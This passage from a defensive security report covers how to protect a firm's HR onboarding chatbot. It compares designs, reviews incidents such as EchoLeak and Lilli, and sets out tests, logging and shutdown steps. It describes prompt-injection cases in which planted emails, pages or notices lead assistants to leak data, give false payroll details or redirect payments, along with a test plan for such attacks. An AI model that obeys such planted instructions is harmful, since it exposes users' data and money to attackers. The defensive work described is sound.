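Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the request is badly worded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action can be harmless alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, an assistant might ask to share a folder with a contractor on Monday and to move a salary list into it on Tuesday. The paper proposes requests that restate what the user wanted, cover one exact action, spell out the combined result and make claims the user can check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests why the result needs spelling out. People in its preliminary study often decided whether to look further by whether the output visibly worked, and a fluent email to the wrong address would pass that test.

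People seem to think harder about fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that its users reject 3 per cent of the assistant's individual requests but 39 per cent of its plans. Much of that gap may reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than concern about danger, but it at least shows that people read the plans.

The firm can confirm rare, serious actions outside the chat instead of relying on a button in it. If each of the example firm's 2,000 employees changes bank account once every five years, HR handles 400 changes a year, or about eight a week. At five minutes per call, ringing each employee on a known number would take 40 minutes a week. This would be impractical for emails, because staff send thousands of them.

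### Three versions of the same chatbot

| Version | What a successful injection could do | Rules that contain it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: HR-approved pages, no tools | Give wrong answers; send out text typed earlier in the chat | Approved links only; no outside images | Tickets, answers about their own records, help with writing |
| B: also the employee's own records | Also expose or misreport her pay, address and leave | As in A, plus read-only access through her login | Making changes in the chat |
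| C: mail, shared drives and changes to records | Also send out anything she can open, and redirect her salary | Data-flow rules on every message; changes confirmed outside the chat | Many open-ended tasks; speed; nearly three times the tokens |

Version A can do even less than the firm's current chatbot, which can open tickets. An attacker would have to get a false page past the person who approves pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk of planted text in internal documents as low, partly because the company can usually find out which employee was responsible. If 300 pages need ten minutes each, the first review takes 50 hours, and after that someone has to read only the changes. The chat has no actions for a person to confirm. A busy reviewer could still approve a false payroll guide. The approved list of links would keep the guide's web address out of the answer, but the guide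 could give a telephone number instead.

In version B, the new hire can also ask how much leave she has left. The lookup runs under her login, so it can't return a colleague's record, whatever the model requests. A planted page could still affect everyone who asks the question it answers, but each lookup would return only that person's own record. When the assistant can't send data out, each person's data stays on her own screen, and the worst remaining risk is that the assistant tells her something false about it, such as that payroll has lost her bank details.

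The firm can remove that risk too by using the action-selector pattern for records. The model chooses an action such as "show leave balance", and ordinary software fetches and displays the figure. Because the model never receives the figure, planted text cannot steal or change it. The drawback is that the model cannot explain a payslip it has not received, so it cannot tell the new employee why her tax went up this month. The firm could allow that question through a separate model call that receives the payslip and one fixed page about tax codes, with no search results. With read-only access, she also has to visit the payroll portal to change anything, but she would have to prove her identity there anyway.

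Version C is a general assistant, and anyone who can email the employee can try to instruct it. Under the privilege-drop rule, it could do almost nothing after reading outside mail. CaMeL or FIDES would restore part of its usefulness, because the software could let it reply to a colleague with a document that the colleague has permission to open. Messages to outsiders would still need approval, and a user who handles 30 a day would soon approve them without reading them. Making the assistant read-only would stop it from sending or changing anything, but planted text could still make it leave an urgent email out of a summary.

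Payroll changes need a narrower rule than a general limit on data flows. *APEX* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice announces a €100 increase, but an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient's account. The software accepts only the increase from the notice and takes the account number from the bank's existing record, so it blocks the assistant's proposed payment to the attacker's account. In version C, the firm could accept a new bank account only from a form that the employee completes after signing in. No email could then redirect her salary, and nobody would need to spot a suspicious request. But the assistant would do little to help her change her bank details, so the firm might as well link to the form.

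Version B therefore loses little usefulness for onboarding. Its restrictions do not depend on anyone staying alert, and most of the tasks it cannot do end at a form or portal. Version C loses much more because it cannot help with the everyday writing and correspondence that staff use public tools for.

### Measuring the loss

For a fixed-plan design such as CaMeL, the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the share of tasks that need a change of plan midway. A firm can estimate that share by sampling real requests. If 10 per cent of a sample of 400 need replanning, the true share is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. The existing chatbot's log is not enough on its own, because people stop asking for things the chatbot cannot do. A few dozen volunteers would provide a better sample if they spent two weeks noting what they asked of any assistant or colleague.

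The firm would then need to run the same tasks through each version. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a good model because it compares permission schemes by the required actions completed, the excessive actions blocked, the number of requests shown to users and the total time people spent on them. An adaptive attacker should also try to break each version, and the testers should plant dangerous requests to see whether users refuse them. No published test appears to combine these measures for an onboarding chatbot.

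A trial with real recruits would be even more convincing. The firm could give half of them version B and half version C with invented mail and records, then compare how quickly they finished their set-up and how often they rang the help desk. A firm that takes on six people a week would have about 13 in each group after a month, enough to detect only a very large difference, and about 156 after a year. A supplier with hundreds of customers could get the answer in weeks and would have the logs to check it.

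## Which weakness to fix first

The example firm has a launch date and a small IT team, so it has to decide which weakness to fix first. The table lists the incidents described so far.

| Incident | Route in | Account needed | Within reach | From report to repair | Misuse outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Staff pasted text into ChatGPT | No attacker | Source code, contents of a meeting | No repair; Samsung restricted the tools | Not established |
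| EchoLeak, 2025 | Planted email | No | What the victim's Copilot could open | About four months | Microsoft found none |
| McHire, 2025 | Guessed password, then unchecked record numbers | Yes, any McHire account | Up to 64 million applicants' records | About a day | Paradox.ai found none |
| Copilot label fault, 2026 | Software error | No attacker | Labelled emails the user had written | Fix under way within 20 days | None, according to Microsoft |
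| Sears Home Services, 2026 | Databases without passwords | No | 3.7 million transcripts, 1.4 million recordings | Soon after the report | Not established |
| Lilli, 2026 | Missing login, flawed query | No | 46.5 million messages, writable prompts | One day | McKinsey found none affecting client data |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Instructions inside a link | No, but the victim had to click | What the victim's Copilot could search | Repaired by 4 June; report date unknown | Microsoft found none |
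| ReLeak (three flaws), 2026 | Planted email | No | What the victim's Copilot could open | 28 to 109 days | Cato knew of none |

Six of the eight entries come from researchers who looked for flaws and published what they found, so they show what an attacker could do but are poor evidence of how often attacks happen. The table also misses leaks that nobody reports. An employee who gets a colleague's salary from a chatbot has no reason to tell anyone, and the firm has no reason to publicize the leak if it finds out. The lack of a simple oversharing case in the table is therefore only weak evidence against the view that excessive access is the main danger.

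Second-hand accounts can overstate the evidence for criminal use. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, an incident-monitor entry labelled as AI-generated, treats SearchLeak as exploited, but it names no victim, and Microsoft's advisory marks the flaw as unexploited. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from a consulting firm, reports that Lilli exposed the "credentials" of 57,000 users, but CodeWall claimed only that user accounts were exposed.

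The incidents differed in scale. At Lilli, McHire and Sears, a single weakness exposed records about a large share of the people who had used the system. SearchLeak exposed one victim's emails, calendar entries and indexed files, according to The Next Web, and the attacker would have needed each further victim to click. The Copilot email attacks also worked one mailbox at a time, although sending the same email to 2,000 people takes almost no effort.

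Repair times differ too. McKinsey and Paradox.ai each closed a hole in about a day, while Microsoft took weeks or months to fix Copilot. Shutting an unprotected address is easier than changing a product that many firms are using, so the difference is weak evidence of which company tried harder. These times also exclude the years before anyone noticed the holes at Lilli and McHire. Customers may also learn little after a repair. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, two of the three ReLeak flaws still had no full entry in the public vulnerability database when Cato announced them.

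### What the breach surveys add

The Ponemon Institute interviews breached organisations each year for a report that IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses. The 2026 report covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026), across 16 countries and 17 industries (SecureWorld, 2026). The law firm Baker Donelson reports that 21 per cent of the breaches involved AI systems, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. IBM (2025) drew the earlier figure from 600 organisations, another 8 per cent of which did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI.

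The survey covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so 21 per cent is not the chance that a firm with a chatbot will suffer one. If the example firm had a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the survey would suggest about a 1 per cent chance of one involving AI. The figure also covers AI systems of every kind, and it may have risen partly because more firms now have such systems to attack.

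Access controls are where the survey is most useful. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls, against 97 per cent in 2025. That needs a comparison, because only 40 per cent of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, the 602 organisations divide roughly like this:

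| | AI breach | Other breach only | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| Lacked them | 116 | 245 | 32% |

Organisations without proper access controls were about eight times as likely to report an AI breach. The true effect is probably smaller. The top-left cell holds only about ten organisations, a firm that has just had a breach is more likely to judge its controls improper, and firms that control access to AI may be careful in other ways. Even a twofold difference would justify the modest cost of a login check. "Access controls" could mean a login on every address or correct permissions on every document. IBM's figures do not separate the two, so they support both the software view and the excessive-access view.

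The causes seem to lie more in software, as the most common were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and misconfigured cloud services (27 per cent). Prompt injection was among the most expensive AI incidents, with an average loss of $5.89 million against $4.99 million for all breaches. This suggests that some organisations attribute real losses to prompt injection, but IBM does not name them or identify the systems involved, so the figure does not confirm that criminals have stolen from anyone through a workplace assistant.

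### Old flaws are cheaper to find

CodeWall's agent needed only two hours and about $20 of model usage to break into Lilli. CodeWall also says the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing recent updates to Lilli and the firm's public policy on reporting flaws. A criminal's agent could just as easily search for firms that have announced a new staff chatbot.

AI agents also help researchers find attacks that use planted instructions. Aim Security's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months learning how Copilot worked before it found EchoLeak. For ReLeak, Simonovich and his colleagues used AI agents and found three separate ways to get data out. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because the team already knew Copilot well by the time of ReLeak.

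Cheap searching matters most to small firms, which used to be protected because they weren't worth an attacker's trouble. Suppose one in-house chatbot in 200 has an open address like Lilli's. At $20 a try, an attacker would spend about $4,000 on average to find one. With a hired expert at $5,000 a try, the same search would cost $1 million. The $20 is the founder's figure for a run that succeeded, and harder targets would cost more, but even ten times that price would be low.

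IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, but most of those attacks used deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, so the figure does not measure this change. Half of the organisations surveyed used AI agents to detect and contain attacks, but only 18 per cent used them to look for weaknesses. The example firm could use such an agent to test its own chatbot for roughly what an attacker would pay.

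Help Net Security's *Cycode pairs AI pentesting with automated fixes for app and API flaws* (2026) describes a commercial product whose agents read the code, sign in as real users and attempt the attack. After a repair, the product repeats the attack and closes the case once the attack has failed twice in a row. Two failures are good evidence that a database flaw is fixed, because such a flaw normally responds the same way each time, but they are poor evidence that a prompt injection flaw is fixed. An attack that works one time in ten would fail twice in a row 81 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

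### An order for the example firm

A firm that wrote its own chatbot should fix ordinary software flaws first, because in the incidents above they exposed the most people and took about a day to repair. It should check logins, record permissions and database queries, and move the system prompt to where the chatbot cannot change it.

The misplaced salary list should be moved the same day, since that takes only minutes. A full clean-up of the shared drives can wait if the chatbot searches only reviewed pages. The approved links and the block on outside images come next because they limit what a planted page can do. Filters and a more resistant model are worth having, but they come last because they only make successful attacks rarer.

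A firm that buys Copilot should instead start with permissions, because Microsoft writes and repairs the code and permissions are the main thing the customer controls. Adding tools also changes the order. If the example firm gave its chatbot access to email, the rules on what it may send would have to be in place before launch.

### Tests before launch and after each change

The firm can run most of its tests on a copy of the chatbot with the same settings but invented data, so that no recruit receives a planted answer. It should repeat the login, link and prompt tests on the live system, because forgotten accounts and public documentation, like those at McHire and McKinsey, may exist only there.

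| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without a login | Calls every address the software accepts with no login, then with an expired one, then tries administrators' functions as a recruit; varies field names as well as values | The software refuses and logs every request |
| Restricted file | Creates two invented pay lists, one for HR only and one for all staff, and asks for both in 50 ways from a recruit's test account | Search returns the open list and never the restricted one |
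| Changed permission | Restricts the open list to HR and keeps asking | The list disappears from results within an hour |
| Planted instructions | Adds pages with harmless hidden instructions, some asking for a dummy code inside a link or image | No outside address appears or loads; the model obeys in none of 299 varied attempts |
| False guide | Emails HR a payroll guide with a wrong address, with the HR director's agreement | HR rings the supplier and rejects the guide |
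| Altered prompt | Tries to edit the system prompt through the chatbot's database account, then edits it as an administrator | The first edit fails; the second raises an alert within five minutes |
| Ticket flood | Asks the chatbot for 100 tickets | The software stops at five |

The second test includes the open pay list as a control, because if the search returned neither list, the tester would learn only that the search was broken. The tester should check the retrieval log as well as the answers, since a model may receive a restricted passage and not quote it. The chatbot should also answer questions about the restricted list exactly as it would if the list did not exist, so that its answers do not reveal that it does.

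Ordinary software enforces the rules that most of the tests check, so a single failure on any of those tests should stop the launch. The exception is the test of whether the model obeys a planted instruction. If none of 299 varied attempts succeeds, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that attacks like those tested succeed less than 1 per cent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). That is probably good enough for a chatbot that can only open tickets, provided it also passes the link test.

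Milliman's white paper shows why the tests should cover more than what users type. The firm built a travel assistant protected by instructions and a filter on the user's message, then hired DeepKeep, a security company, which found nine problems by attacking it through its public interface. A polite follow-up question made the assistant reveal its database query, a broad request triggered so many tool calls that an outside service cut it off, and the testers got the booking function to insert fake records and add a column to a table. The example firm would avoid the last of these by giving its chatbot a database account with no right to change tables.

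In Milliman's own test, a hotel owner added a false official notice to the hotel's record, claiming that its rivals had lost their licences. The assistant told a later customer that only this hotel was available. The false payroll guide would work in much the same way.

Milliman then tried DeepKeep's commercial filter on users' messages. It missed 6 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of honest requests, both within the agreed limit of 10 per cent. Allowing up to 10 per cent of attacks through is too lax when an attacker can keep trying. DeepKeep ran the attacks and also sells the filter, so a buyer should ask for an independent test.

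A change means a new model version, tool, document source or chat page, or an edit to the system prompt. The login, restricted-file, link and prompt tests are simple to automate, so the firm can run them every night. It needs to run the 299 attempts only when the model, prompt or search settings change. The firm should ask its supplier for a fixed model version, since otherwise the model could change without the firm knowing. The false-guide test depends on people's habits and loses its value if staff expect it, so twice a year is enough.

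### What to log and how to shut the chatbot off

The year-long record described earlier, with each user, time, document and web address, needs more detail to be useful after a break-in. For every answer, the software should also record the model version and a digital fingerprint of the system prompt in use. It should log each tool call, refused request and change to prompts or permissions as well. If an intruder rewrote the prompt, the firm could then list everyone who received an answer under the altered version.

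The chatbot should be able to add entries to this log but not read or delete them. The log also needs its own login. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the Sears exposure as an ordinary failure to restrict access, made worse by the practice of recording every interaction.

Some events should lead staff to shut the chatbot off without waiting for proof. These include a prompt that differs from the approved copy, a request from the chat page to an unknown server, or a recruit reporting a payroll address that HR does not recognise. A named person on each help desk shift should have the authority to act alone. The steps are:

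1. Block the chatbot at the company's login service, outside its own software, because an intruder may control that software.
2. Cancel the keys that let it reach the search index, the ticket system and the model supplier.
3. Replace the chat page with a plain page that gives HR's telephone number and the real payroll link.
4. Copy the logs, database and settings before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
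5. Compare the prompt, permissions and documents with the approved versions, and search the log for everyone who received a bad answer.
6. Ring those people, since an email about a false payroll address looks like another fraud.

Under the GDPR, the firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It should restart the chatbot only when the original attack fails, the full set of tests passes and new keys are in place. A rehearsal before launch should get from the first alarm to step 3 within ten minutes. This is easier for an onboarding bot than for most systems, because employees can still use the handbook or phone HR.

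### What OWASP, ETSI and NIST ask for

OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language model applications puts prompt injection first. It also covers sensitive information disclosure, excessive powers for the assistant, poisoned data and weaknesses in the search index, for which it recommends storage that enforces access permissions. It advises regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. Because the list focuses on risks specific to language models, a firm that followed it alone could miss the flaws at Lilli and McHire. OWASP covers missing logins and unchecked record numbers in a separate list for application interfaces, and the example firm needs both lists. Milliman used a third OWASP list, for AI agents, which adds risks such as misused tools and corrupted memory.

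ETSI, the European standards body, published TS 104 223 in 2025. It sets 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, and divides the duties among developers, operators and those who look after the data. A firm that writes its own chatbot is both developer and operator, so it has the duties of both. These include keeping an inventory of assets, securing interfaces, documenting prompts, testing before deployment, logging what users and the system do, and keeping a tested plan for incidents. ETSI also asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The standard comes closest to the test plan above, though it is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

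NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is a broader catalogue of suggested actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, as well as topics such as bias and copyright, and includes arrangements for deactivating a system that does not work as intended. A small firm would have to pick out the few actions that apply to an onboarding bot. In 2025 NIST also began adapting its general security controls to AI systems, including assistants of this kind.

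All three call for testing, but none specifies how many attacks a tester should try, what success rate is too high, or how long a search index may go on using an old permission. They also don't give a small firm the order in which to fix weaknesses, since OWASP's ranking reflects risks across the whole industry. The one-hour limit, the 299 attempts and the ten-minute shutdown are therefore the example firm's own choices to justify. It should write down its reasons before the first test, so that the results don't influence them.
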